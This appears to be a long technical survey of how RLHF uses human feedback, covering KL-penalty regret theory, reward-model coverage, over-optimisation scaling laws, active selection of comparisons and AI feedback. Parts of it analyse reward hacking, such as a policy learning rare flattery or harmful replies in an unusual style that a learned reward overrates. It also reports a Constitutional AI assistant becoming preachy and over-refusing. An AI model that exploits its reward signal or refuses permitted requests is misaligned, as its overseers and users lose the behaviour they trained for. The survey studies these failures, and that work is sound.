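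Since 2024, theorists have proved fast rates for RLHF with a KL penalty. In these results, a policy's score is its average reward minus the penalty, and its penalised regret is the gap between that score and the best possible one.

Suppose the assistant can send one of two emails. It starts by sending them equally often, the penalty strength β is 1, and the better email's reward is 1.0 higher. The best penalised policy sends the better email 73.1% of the time. If the assistant overestimates the reward gap as 1.2, it sends that email 76.9% of the time. It then gets more reward but incurs a larger penalty, and near the best policy these two changes almost cancel, so the penalised regret is only 0.0037. If it estimates the gap as 1.1, which halves the error, the penalised regret falls to 0.00095, about a quarter as much.

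Without a penalty, the assistant always sends whichever email looks better, so a small error can make it send the worse one every time. An error of 0.2 in the estimated gap can make it choose an email that is worse by almost 0.2, and halving the error only halves that loss. With n answers, errors in the estimated rewards shrink like 1/√n, so in the worst case regret shrinks like 1/√n without the penalty, while penalised regret shrinks like 1/n.

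The penalty also keeps the assistant trying different replies. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, observe that the best penalised policy changes the probability of any reply by a factor of at most e^(1/β) if rewards lie between 0 and 1. With β at 1, a reply that the starting policy gave 10% of the time keeps a probability of at least 3.7%. Without the penalty, a learner might drop this reply after a few unlucky answers and never learn that it was good.

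### Results from 2024 to 2026

Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, proved the first 1/ε guarantee for the usual theoretical setting for RLHF, in which the policy gives one reply to each prompt. Their method collects feedback in two stages and works with either ratings or comparisons if the starting policy has good coverage. For ratings, they also proved that in the worst case any method needs at least about 1/(βε) or 1/ε² answers, whichever is smaller, times a factor for the size of the class of reward functions.

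A year later, Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, removed the coverage condition and reduced total regret from order √T to order log T. Their algorithm adds a bonus to a reply's estimated reward when the estimate is uncertain, so the policy tries such replies more often. They prove the regret bound for ratings and say that known techniques would extend it to comparisons.

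Wu and colleagues proved logarithmic regret for comparisons with a simpler algorithm that uses no bonus. In each round, the algorithm samples one reply from the current policy and one from the starting policy, and a person picks the better one. It then refits the reward to all the answers so far and switches to the policy that scores best on that estimate after the penalty. This is greedy sampling, which usually works badly in reinforcement learning because the learner settles too early on whatever looks best. Without the penalty, no algorithm can do better than √T regret in the worst case.

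The bounds for both the bonus and the greedy algorithm grow with the eluder dimension, which can be very large for complex reward functions. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (Wang, Hong and Wang, 2026) removes the eluder dimension from the greedy bound. It shows that the penalised regret in round t is at most 1/β times the expected squared error of the estimated reward, which falls roughly as 1/t. Total penalised regret therefore grows slowly, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on over a million rounds adds up to only 14.4.

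In exchange, their greedy bound for ratings contains the factor e^(2/β) where the bound for the bonus algorithm contains the eluder dimension. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the greedy bound is smaller if the eluder dimension exceeds 7.4 at β = 1, or 485 million at β = 0.1. Wang and colleagues conclude that greedy sampling has the better guarantee when the penalty is strong, and deliberate exploration does when it is weak.

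In *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Liu (2026) finds the best possible rate for tasks with many steps when the learner already knows all the rewards. Each sample shows which situation follows an action and contains no human answer, so the result measures how much practice a system needs once the rewards are known.

| Result | What it counts | Growth | Main extra factor |
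|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 2023 | Comparisons, with practice counted separately | 1/ε² | 1/α² |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2024 | Ratings or comparisons | 1/ε | 1/β, plus a cost for coverage |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2025 | Ratings | log T | Eluder dimension times 1/β |
| Wu and colleagues, 2025 | Comparisons | log T | Eluder dimension times e^(1/β) |
| Wang and colleagues, 2026 | Ratings (also extended to comparisons) | About (log T)² | e^(2/β)/β |
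| Liu, 2026 | Environment steps with known rewards | 1/ε while ε is below β | 1/β |

### The regret that the penalty leaves out

A policy with no penalised regret can still be far from what the person wants. In the earlier example of three ways to place an order, the best penalised policy with β at 1 had an average regret of 0.94, even though the assistant knew the owner's rewards exactly. Over 1,000 orders, the owner would lose about 940 points compared with always getting the best option, and none of that loss would count as penalised regret. Liu shows that if the penalty is strong enough, the starting policy is near-optimal in penalised regret before anyone has collected data.

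Weakening the penalty brings the target closer to what the owner wants but requires more data. In Liu's bound, the amount of data grows as 1/(ε × max(ε, β)), where ε is the tolerance and β is the strength of the penalty. For a tolerance of 0.01, this factor is 100 when β is 1, 1,000 when β is 0.1, and 10,000 when β is 0.01 or less. Someone who uses the penalty only to approximate the best unpenalised policy has to set β below ε, and the data needed then grows as 1/ε² again. Zhao and colleagues' lower bound for ratings has the same two regimes.

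So the fast rate is useful when people have an independent reason to stay near the starting policy, for example because it already writes fluent, sensible replies. It doesn't show that a system can learn to maximise the owner's own reward with only 1/ε answers.

### Large reward gaps

Answers about pairs with large reward gaps carry little information, and the factor 1/α² in the preference-to-reward bound accounts for this. The factor is about 91 when the largest reward gap is 2, about 22,600 when it is 5, and about 485 million when it is 10.

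The logarithmic-regret theorems avoid such numbers by assuming that rewards lie between 0 and 1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, raters would then prefer one reply to another at most 73% of the time. Real preferences are often stronger, for instance when only one of two answers to a mathematics problem is correct.

In *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trace much of the problem to which replies are compared. Suppose reply A is worth 10, reply B is worth 9, and the starting policy's usual reply is worth 0. Against the usual reply, A loses one comparison in 22,000 and B loses one in 8,100. At the error rates used earlier, establishing that A is better would take roughly 200,000 comparisons of each reply with the usual one. If people compare A directly with B, they pick A 73% of the time, and 35 answers are enough. The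 greedy algorithm of Wu and colleagues always takes one of the two replies from the starting policy, so it would do badly with gaps this large.

Chen and colleagues' algorithm, SE-POPO, works in stages. In each stage, one of the two replies comes from the previous stage's policy, so both replies improve over time and the comparisons stay close. The exploration bonus goes to replies that might win more often, rather than those that might have very high reward. With these changes, the number of answers needed grows as a power of the reward range instead of exponentially. Earlier researchers had conjectured that exponential growth might be unavoidable.

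### Coverage

People can judge only the behaviours they see. Zhao and colleagues measure coverage by comparing two reward functions, either of which might be correct. They divide the functions' squared disagreement on a single reply by their average squared disagreement over the starting policy's replies. The coverage coefficient D² is the largest value of this ratio across all replies and all pairs of such functions.

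In the earlier example, the assistant originally sent the grotesquely flattering email once in a thousand orders. Suppose two reward functions agree about every other email but differ by 9 points on that one. Their squared disagreement on it is 81, which is 1,000 times the average of 0.081, so D² is at least 1,000. D² would be much lower if other emails contained milder flattery and every candidate reward function had to treat the two kinds alike. If the reward functions are weighted sums of d features, a suitable starting policy can bring D² down to about d.

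Ignoring constants and the size of the reward class, the number of answers the two-stage method needs is the larger of D²/β², the coverage term, and 1/(βε), where ε is the tolerance. With D² = 1,000, β = 1 and ε = 0.01, that is 1,000 answers. Most earlier bounds are the product of the two terms, which here would be 100,000. For the same D² and β, the coverage term no longer matters when ε is below 0.001, because 1/(βε) is then larger.

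Methods that keep collecting feedback on the policy's new replies can do without a coverage condition, but people have to be available to answer throughout training. With a fixed dataset, Wu and colleagues still require the data to cover the replies of the best penalised policy. Without the penalty, even that coverage may not be enough for a greedy learner. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao proved that a policy trained on the most likely reward estimate can fail where one trained on a cautious estimate succeeds, because the cautious estimate assigns low rewards to replies that the data covers poorly.

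### When an accurate reward model trains a bad policy

A reward model can be accurate on average but badly wrong about the behaviour that training leads to. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, call this an error-regret mismatch. They measure the model's error as a share of the range of true rewards, averaged over the data, and regret on a scale from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst.

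Their main negative result for training without a penalty applies whenever at least one bad policy's behaviours are rare in the data. If a policy has regret of at least L and its behaviours make up less than ε of the data, some reward model with an average error of at most ε makes a policy with regret of at least L look best.

Suppose the workshop's reward model scores the three ordinary emails correctly, at 7.1, 6.1 and 5.1. Flattery is worth 0 to the owner, but the model scores it at 10. If flattery makes up one email in a thousand in the data, the average error is 0.01 points, or 0.14% of the range of true rewards. The model would look excellent in a test on similar data. But a policy trained to maximise its score would send flattery every time and have a regret of 1, the worst possible.

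A low enough error does rule this out if every possible behaviour appears in the data. Lukas Fluri's summary of the paper gives a bound on that error. For a single choice, the error must be below the share of the rarest behaviour times the tolerated regret, divided by √2. If the rarest behaviour has a share of one in a thousand and the tolerated regret is 10%, the error must be below 0.007%. A language model can produce so many different replies that the rarest have shares very close to zero, so the error would have to be very close to zero too.

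Collecting different data may not help. Suppose the tolerated error is 1% and there are 100 ways to behave badly. Each example can belong to at most one of them, so at least one of these ways makes up no more than 1% of the data. Fluri gives the example of a chatbot that answers a dangerous question but replaces every space with a cat emoji. Training data will contain plenty of ordinary harmful answers for the reward model to penalise, but hardly any in that style.

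The KL penalty helps only partly. Fluri and colleagues prove that if the reward model's error is small enough and the data cover everything, the penalised policy has less regret than the starting policy. But for any fixed error, the penalised policy can still have high regret if the starting policy makes some bad reply rare enough.

This follows from the formula for the best penalised policy. With β at 1, a reply that starts with a probability of one in a thousand must score about 6.9 points above the others to make up more than half of the output. A reply with a probability of one in a million must score 13.8 points above them. The second reply needs only twice the mistaken advantage, but its share of the training data is 1,000 times smaller. Very rare replies can therefore receive extreme scores that barely affect the average error.

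Limiting the scores would prevent this. If the reward model could only give scores between 0 and 1, and β were 1, no reply could become more than 2.7 times as likely as before, so flattery would rise from 0.1% of emails to at most 0.27%. Good replies that the starting policy rarely gives would also remain rare.

These worst-case results count a dataset as unsafe if even one harmful reward model fits it, however unlikely training is to produce that model. Fluri acknowledges in a summary that deep learning usually does better than the worst case and that nobody yet knows how many real failures have this cause. The fast-rate theorems don't contradict these results, because they assume either that new answers are collected as the policy changes or that the class of reward functions is limited, so that answers about common replies also constrain the scores of rare ones.

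### Measurements of over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of how true reward changes as a policy optimises a learned reward. Measuring true reward with people would have taken too many answers, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90,000 of them. They then optimised policies against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

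One of their methods was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n replies and the proxy picks its favourite. The gold score first rose and then fell, following the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b depend on the proxy. The gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and is gone by d = a/b, where the KL divergence is four times as large. The team proposed this curve after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted new results for n up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, the formula has log d in place of the last d.

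Simple random noise in the proxy would not produce this decline. If the proxy equalled the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the gold reward, the gold score would keep rising about half as much as the proxy score. Since it fell, the proxies' errors must have had a different form. Errors concentrated in unusual replies, as in the flattery example, would produce such a decline.

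More comparisons raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that threshold, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as much data helped, but training on the same data four times did not. Larger reward models did not cross the threshold much sooner, although Gao and colleagues mention that other internal findings contradicted this. The 2,000 figure comes from GPT-3 models and artificial labels, so it isn't a general minimum for human feedback.

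The KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, and it did not improve the score a policy reached at a given distance from its starting point. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could depend heavily on their training settings.

*Direct Preference Optimization* removed the separate reward model, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) shows that methods of this kind also over-optimise. The curve for reinforcement learning fits these methods' results too, when GPT-4's judgements are used in place of true reward. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), retraining reward models on new human feedback slows over-optimisation, but each round brings a smaller gain. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) notes that several evaluations since 2024 distinguish a reward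 model's accuracy from the performance of the policy trained on it.

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the best achievable gain grows as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that training allows. In their theoretical model, the rewards of different replies are independent and follow a normal distribution. M comparisons involve at most 2M replies, and the best of N such replies is about √(2 log N) standard deviations above average. Raising M from 600 to 300,000 therefore raises the ceiling on the gain only from about 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations, even if every reply suits every prompt. The formula also implies that engineers should let the policy move further from its starting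 point as they collect more comparisons, with K growing as log M.

This slow growth is compatible with fast convergence because the fast-rate theorems measure the distance to the best policy for a fixed penalty and a limited class of reward functions. In the model of Aouad and colleagues, by contrast, answers about one reply give no information about replies that nobody has compared, and there is always a better reply left to find.

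Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest proxy, with noiseless labels, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, log M explained 99.0% and √M explained 80.3%. The first two results were too close to show which form was right, but √(log M) fitted significantly better than log M with the larger proxies and noiseless labels. The trend persisted when noise changed a third of the labels, but nobody has yet tested it with answers from people.

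## How language models improve with more human answers

Data efficiency compares how many human answers two methods need to reach the same result. If one method needs 200,000 answers and another needs 20,000, the second is ten times as data-efficient. This ratio can depend on the result chosen. A method might need half as many answers as another for a small improvement and a tenth as many for a large one. The ratio also leaves out computing and the time each answer takes.

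Most attempts to improve data efficiency change when people answer or what they compare. In offline collection, engineers gather all the answers before training starts, while in online collection they keep asking people about the model's newest replies as it learns. Active selection means choosing the questions whose answers should teach the most, instead of choosing at random.

### Robots and Atari games

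In 2017, Christiano and colleagues collected human answers during training and actively selected which questions to ask. With 700 answers per task, their agents did nearly as well on eight simulated robotics tasks as agents trained on the true reward. On seven Atari games, they used 5,500 answers per game and got mixed results. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 answers.

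Collecting human answers throughout training mattered. When the team gathered them all at the start, the reward model captured only part of each task. In the game Pong, one agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so its rallies never ended.

Active selection was less reliable. The team trained three reward models on different random samples of the answers, then asked people about the pairs of clips on which the models' predictions differed most. On some tasks, this worked worse than asking about random pairs.

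### Where more data stops helping

In RLHF, "more data" can mean more human answers for the reward model or more prompts for training the policy, and those prompts need no human answers. Hou, Du and colleagues tested both in *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024). When they trained policies on more than 200,000 prompts, scores on mathematics and programming tests rose quickly and then barely moved, although the scores the reward model gave kept rising. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that performance fell when the share of newly collected training data rose from 10% to 20% or 50%, and suggests that good prompts are scarce.

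Hou and colleagues trained a reward model on up to 11,000 mathematics questions with up to 40 solutions each, then had it pick the best of several new solutions. Its choices improved as they added questions, which helped more than adding solutions to existing questions.

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, cite that study as evidence that RLHF gains little even from much more preference data. The results don't support this reading, because the plateau appeared as practice prompts were added, and the test of reward-model data used right-or-wrong labels for mathematics, not people's preferences. It was still unknown how performance grows with the number of human answers, and Asghari, Chute and colleagues set out to answer that question.

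### Four ways to use 200,000 answers

Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind started with the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma, one of Google's open language models, already trained to imitate demonstrations. They used 200,000 training prompts on subjects such as writing, coding and science, and kept 1,000 others for the final evaluation. For each training prompt, a method chose two replies and received one answer about which was better. Answers arrived in batches of 64, so a full run had 3,125 batches.

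The answers in the experiment came from a simulator rather than people. The simulator was a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. It scored both replies, used the scores to calculate the Bradley-Terry probability of preferring each one, and chose between them at random with those probabilities. The team measured success by the win rate, the average probability that the simulator preferred the trained model's reply to the starting model's.

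| Method | Replies compared | When training happens |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | Two from the starting model | Once, after all the answers |
| Periodic | Two from the latest retrained model | From scratch after every 25,600 answers |
| Online | Two picked at random from 16 by the current model | After every 64 answers |
| Information-directed exploration | The most informative two of 16 by the current model | After every 64 answers |

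Information-directed exploration needed fewer than 20,000 answers to reach the win rate that offline training reached with 200,000. Periodic and online training also did much better than offline training, so the tenfold reduction combines the effects of online collection, active selection and changes to the training algorithm.

The online methods also get more training data from each human answer. They generate 32 replies per answer, 16 to the prompt in the question and 16 to another prompt that needs no human answer. The policy then trains on the replies that the reward model scores highest and lowest, and on the pair in the question.

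### Preventing collapse

When the policy trains on a pair of replies, the signal for each reply is its estimated chance of beating the other, minus one half. If reply A has an estimated 80% chance of beating reply B, A's signal is +0.3 and B's is −0.3. Training then makes the policy more likely to produce A and less likely to produce B.

Models trained with earlier online methods of this kind improved for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant, which they call an affirmative nudge, to every signal. For example, a constant of 0.02 would change signals of +0.30 and −0.30 to +0.32 and −0.28. Training more slowly, or returning to a version saved before the collapse, also avoided the problem but gave lower win rates.

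A likely explanation is that the original signals cancel out, rewarding only the difference between the two replies. Training can widen that difference by making both replies less likely, as long as B's probability falls faster. The lost probability then goes to text that the reward model has never scored. The nudge counteracts this drift by slightly favouring whatever the model has written.

The KL penalty also differs from the usual one. It keeps the policy near a moving average of its own recent versions instead of near the starting model, so the policy can move much further from the starting model over a long run. The fast-rate theorems described earlier assume a fixed starting policy, so they don't cover this case.

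### Choosing the most informative pair

An ordinary reward model gives each reply a single score without showing how certain that score is. To measure uncertainty, the DeepMind team added an ensemble of 100 small reward estimators that share the same underlying language model. Each estimator adds the output of a network with fixed random weights to the output of a network trained on the human answers. After many similar comparisons, the trained networks compensate for the random ones and the 100 estimates agree. The estimates differ when there have been few such comparisons, because the random outputs have not been offset. The ensemble adds less than 5% to the number of parameters.

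Sixteen replies form 120 pairs. For each pair, every estimator gives a probability that the first reply wins, and the method collects feedback on the pair whose probabilities vary most.

This kind of disagreement differs from a close call. Suppose the workshop assistant has written two emails that differ only in their greeting, and all 100 estimators give each email a 50% chance of being the one the owner prefers. Her answer would be a coin toss and would teach the assistant almost nothing. If, for another pair, half the estimators give the first email a 90% chance and the other half give it 10%, her answer is strong evidence about which half is right.

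In one of the paper's examples, the prompt asks whether a passage about water-rich vegetables is positive or negative. The least informative pair of replies was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative pair was "positive" and "Neutral."

### The projected thousandfold gain

Asghari and colleagues also project that exploration with one million answers would match offline training with one billion. To get this figure, they fitted the win rates of both methods with the curve

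$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

where n is the number of answers and each method has its own a and b. At n = a the win rate is 50%, a tie with the starting model. A larger b means that the rate of losses, 1 − w, falls faster.

Let a₀ and b₀ describe offline training, and a₁ and b₁ exploration. The two methods have the same win rate when

$$\left(\frac{n_0}{a_0}\right)^{b_0} = \left(\frac{n_1}{a_1}\right)^{b_1}$$

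Solving for n₀ and dividing by n₁ gives the data efficiency of exploration:

$$\frac{n_0}{n_1} = C\, n_1^{\,b_1/b_0 - 1}, \qquad C = a_0\, a_1^{-b_1/b_0}$$

If the exponents are equal, the gain is the same at every scale. If exploration has the larger exponent, the gain grows without limit as a power of n₁.

The headline gain is about 10 at 20,000 answers and 1,000 at one million, so it grows 100-fold when the number of answers grows 50-fold. This implies that b₁/b₀ − 1 = ln 100 / ln 50 ≈ 1.18, so the exponent for exploration (b₁) is about 2.2 times the exponent for offline training (b₀). If halving the loss took ten times as many answers with exploration, it would take about 150 times as many with offline training.

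The projection is least reliable for the offline curve. The experiment had 200,000 answers, and the projection extends the exploration curve to five times that number but the offline curve to 5,000 times. Over that range, small changes in the ratio of the two curves' exponents greatly change the projected gain, even with the gain at 20,000 answers held at 10.

| Ratio of exponents | Gain at one million answers | Offline answers needed to match |
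|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10 | 10 million |
| 1.8 | about 230 | 230 million |
| 2.18 | about 1,000 | 1 billion |
| 2.5 | about 3,500 | 3.5 billion |

The shape of the curve is uncertain too. For very small n, the formula gives negative win rates, but a model that has received no answers would tie with the starting model. For large n, the formula gives win rates approaching 100% for both methods. If exploration actually levelled off below that, the gain from exploration would eventually stop growing.

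Aouad and colleagues found √(log M) growth for M offline comparisons, which is much slower than the growth assumed in this curve. If both methods followed √(log M) with different constants, matching M exploration answers would take about M^1.23 offline answers, and the tenfold gain at 20,000 answers would rise to only about 25-fold at one million. Their theoretical limit applies only when engineers choose the pairs without any information about the rewards, so it doesn't rule out a larger gain from online methods, which use earlier answers to choose later pairs.

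So the tenfold gain is a measurement, and the thousandfold gain depends mostly on a choice of formula.

### When active selection helps

Asghari and colleagues put the gains in earlier work on active selection at two to five times, though several of the same researchers had already reported a larger gain. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) matched the result of 30,000 ordinary questions with about a tenth as many. It used double Thompson sampling, which draws an estimator at random from an ensemble and takes the reply it scores highest, then keeps drawing until another estimator scores a different reply highest. Each of the two replies therefore has some chance of being the best.

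In that 2024 study, asking about the pair with the most disagreement worked well at first but later fell far behind. All the replies came from a fixed model, so the rule could waste questions on replies that earlier answers had already shown to be poor. The same rule succeeded in 2026, perhaps because the language model was also learning and so wrote fewer poor replies as it trained.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared rules for selecting pairs of replies from 30 language models, with another language model as the judge. It used the chosen pairs to train one model with DPO, which fits the policy directly to comparisons, and to train a separate reward model. The table shows improvements over the starting model on scales from 0 to 1.

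| Pairs chosen | Average of four benchmarks after DPO | Reward-model benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Most uncertain | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| Likely best against likely worst | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| 32-billion against 0.6-billion-parameter model, no judge | 0.137 | 0.100 |

The two rules that favor pairs with large gaps in quality did well on both measures. DPO gave better results with 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons chosen by these rules than with 60,000 random ones. Answers about large gaps carry little information about the exact reward, but they give DPO clear examples of good and bad replies. This helps because DPO makes the preferred reply more likely and the rejected one less likely. Double Thompson sampling tended to pair two strong replies, which gave DPO less to learn from.

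The method in the last row uses no judge and assumes the larger model's reply is always better, yet it had the highest average benchmark score after DPO. Models can therefore score well on these benchmarks by imitating a stronger model, whether or not their training data contain any judgements.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent gain from active selection in online DPO, with models of up to 7 billion parameters. The selection rule picked the prompts on which the model's replies were most uncertain, then the pairs with the largest predicted difference in reward. Win rates were no better than with random pairs, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. The rule helped with one fragile model, Gemma-2B. Random selection cut that model's general test scores by 10 to 12 points on average in two of the experiments, with huge variation between runs, while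 active selection left them almost unchanged.

Unlike the DeepMind team, Oh and colleagues measured uncertainty from the policy's own probabilities, without a separate reward model or an ensemble. The DeepMind team also tried online training without a reward model, and it did only somewhat better than offline training. Active selection may need a good estimate of the system's uncertainty to beat choosing questions at random.

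Another approach is to ignore uncertainty that doesn't affect behaviour. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, compare pairs of reward functions that fit the answers so far, for example by how similarly they rank the behaviours that matter. Their method then picks the question expected to increase this similarity most. If every supplier the workshop uses accepts the same standard email, the assistant can stop asking about politeness, even if it is still unsure how much politeness matters. In simulated tasks and a language task, the method beat the usual information-gain rule by up to 85% at learning rewards that transfer to new settings.

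Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, instead encourage the policy to write replies that differ in ways people have seldom compared. Their bonus for a pair of replies is

$$b = \gamma\sqrt{\psi^\top V^{-1}\psi}$$

where ψ is the difference between the two replies' features, γ sets the size of the bonus, and V is the matrix Σ_D + λI from the earlier error bound, with a sum over past comparisons in place of the average. If past pairs hardly differed in politeness, a pair that does differ in it earns a larger bonus. Zhang and colleagues report better results than earlier exploration bonuses, although their proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features.

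### Offline answers and offline replies

*Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) reports that offline training can match online training. This seems to conflict with the DeepMind result because the two papers use "offline" differently. In DeepMind's offline method, only the human answers come from a fixed set. In the second stage, the policy still writes new replies, and an existing reward model scores them without new human answers. That would count as online training in *Humanline*'s experiments on following instructions, where offline training also uses a fixed set of replies, written by other models.

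Liu and colleagues confirmed that online training worked better than offline training, giving an 8-billion-parameter Llama model a win rate 1.3 to 1.6 times as high on following instructions. Two changes to offline training closed the gap. Training compares the policy with a reference model, and the first change regularly replaces that reference model with a recent version of the policy. The second limits the ratio of the policy's probability for each word to the reference model's, counting any ratio below 0.22 as 0.22 and any above 4.48 as 4.48. These limits imitate how people misjudge the chances of rare and common outcomes.

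According to Chicago Booth's *AI Works Better When It's a Little Bit Human*, the changes raised the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from just over 15% to roughly 25%, about the same as online training. With one common training algorithm, the new method ran more than six times as fast as the online version. Both versions trained on the same number of examples, so the new method saved time and computing but not human answers. The method also needs suitable data. Results were significantly worse when Liu and colleagues trained on the quarter of replies that were least likely under the starting model.

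These experiments don't show whether human answers about a model's newest replies improve it more than answers about its old ones. They suggest that engineers can still improve offline training, and a stronger offline method might need fewer than 200,000 answers to match the results DeepMind got with 20,000.

### From simulated to real answers

The experiments by Asghari et al., Dwaracherla et al., Melikidze et al., Oh et al. and Liu et al. all used models in place of human raters. In the DeepMind experiment, the same simulator also graded the final models. If it overrated confident wording, for example, a method that quickly learned to exploit this would earn a higher win rate without writing better replies, and other judges might not share that bias.

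Christiano and colleagues compared real answers with simulated ones. On the robotics tasks, real answers were between half as useful as simulated ones and equally useful, except on one task where they were clearly better. On most of the Atari games, real answers did about as well as the same number of simulated ones or slightly worse, and often only as well as 40% fewer simulated answers.

A loss of this size doesn't necessarily change data efficiency, because worse answers would slow both methods. A problem that affects one method more than the other is a greater danger. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that questions chosen only for how much information they provide can be hard for people to answer, such as a choice between a very bad behaviour and an irrelevant one. A simulator answers hard questions as quickly as easy ones, but real people might guess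 or take longer, which would reduce the advantage of active selection.

With online collection, training also has to pause while people answer. Collecting 20,000 answers in batches of 64 takes 313 batches. If people took an hour to answer each batch, the run would last 13 days, while an offline project could have everyone answer at once.

No one appears to have published a replication of the DeepMind result, with either real or simulated answers. Asghari and colleagues state that they do not aim to give enough detail for one, and their prompts come from an internal collection. Their experiment also does not show what happens with larger models. Hou and colleagues found that RLHF with a fixed reward model improved a 9-billion-parameter policy by 4.4% on reasoning tests, but a 200-billion-parameter one by only 1.9%.

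A company could run a fairly small first test with people by training one model with each method on 20,000 real answers, then asking people which model's replies they prefer. By the earlier calculation, about 780 comparisons would be enough to detect a 55:45 preference. Measuring the tenfold ratio would still require around 200,000 answers for the offline method.

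## Replacing human answers with answers from models

A language model can answer the questions that developers would otherwise ask people, as the simulated rater did in the DeepMind experiment. Developers also use such answers, which they call AI feedback, to train the models they release. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) works like RLHF, except that a model supplies some or all of the comparisons.

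### How a model judges two replies

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, used an ordinary language model as the judge. The model receives an instruction, a user's request and two replies, numbered 1 and 2, and writes out its reasoning about their quality. The researchers then ask it for the number of the better reply and record the probabilities it gives to "1" and "2". If these are 60% and 40%, they train the reward model to predict a 60% chance that the first reply is better.

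The order of the replies affects the judge model's verdict. When Lee and colleagues swapped the two replies, their largest judge picked the same position both times in 18% of pairs, and their smallest did so in 56%. They had the judge answer twice, once in each order, and averaged the results. This removes a preference for one position but not other biases, such as a preference for long replies.

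People write the judge's instructions and calibrate the judge against human answers. Lee and colleagues tested different instructions on 3,000 to 4,000 human-labelled pairs per task. With the best instructions, the judge agreed with the human answer on 78% of pairs of summaries, 69% of pairs rated for helpfulness and 72% of those rated for harmlessness. Two people agree about summaries 73–77% of the time, so the judge looks as good as a person. However, the test on summaries included only pairs on which the human rater had been confident, which probably raised the judge's agreement rate.

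### Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced RLAIF in *Constitutional AI* (2022). They wanted to train a harmless assistant without asking people which replies were harmful, so they wrote 16 principles, which they called a constitution.

In the first stage, a model trained only to be helpful answers a prompt that invites harm, such as a request for help hacking a neighbour's wifi. The engineers ask it to criticise its reply according to a randomly chosen principle and then rewrite it. They do this four times, then train a fresh model on the rewritten replies. In the second stage, the new model writes two replies to each prompt, and another model picks the one that better fits a randomly chosen principle. One principle is to pick the reply that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The rest of the training works like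 RLHF.

The judge model used 16 principles to supply 182,831 comparisons about harm, which replaced human answers on that subject. People still supplied 135,296 comparisons about helpfulness, wrote 42,496 of the prompts and tested the finished models.

Testers found the new assistant less harmful than one trained on human answers about harm. Part of this advantage came from a change in instructions. The older assistant's raters had chosen the less harmful reply, which taught the assistant to say things like "I can't answer that". Bai and colleagues told the new testers to prefer a reply that explained its objection, so the older assistant did badly on a standard its raters had never applied.

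A practical advantage of written principles is that a model judge can relabel everything overnight when they change, whereas changing the instructions given to people means collecting new answers. When too much training made their assistant preachy and led it to tell users "you are valid, valued, and cared for", Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, and the replies seemed to improve.

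### Results and prices for RLAIF

Lee and colleagues later tested whether AI feedback works as well as human feedback when everything else is the same, which Bai and colleagues had not done. They trained models on the same pairs of replies, labelled either by people or by an AI judge, and had people evaluate the results.

| Measure | Starting model | Human feedback | AI feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
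| Summaries: preferred to starting model | – | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful dialogue: preferred to starting model | – | 64% | 63% |
| Harmless dialogue: share of harmless replies | 64% | 76% | 88% |

The small differences on the first two tasks were not statistically significant. Both kinds of feedback made summaries longer, and raters tend to like longer summaries. Correcting for length lowered the win rates for summaries to 61% with human feedback and 59% with AI feedback.

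Lee and colleagues estimated that a machine label cost $0.06 and a human label $0.67. The machine figure covers two passes through GPT-4 at 2023 prices, and the human figure is what a commercial service charged to read 304 words. Neither includes the cost of setting up the model or training the raters. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs about $1 or more, sometimes above $10, and a machine label less than $0.01. By these estimates, the price of a human label has risen from about 11 times that of a machine label to at least 100 times.

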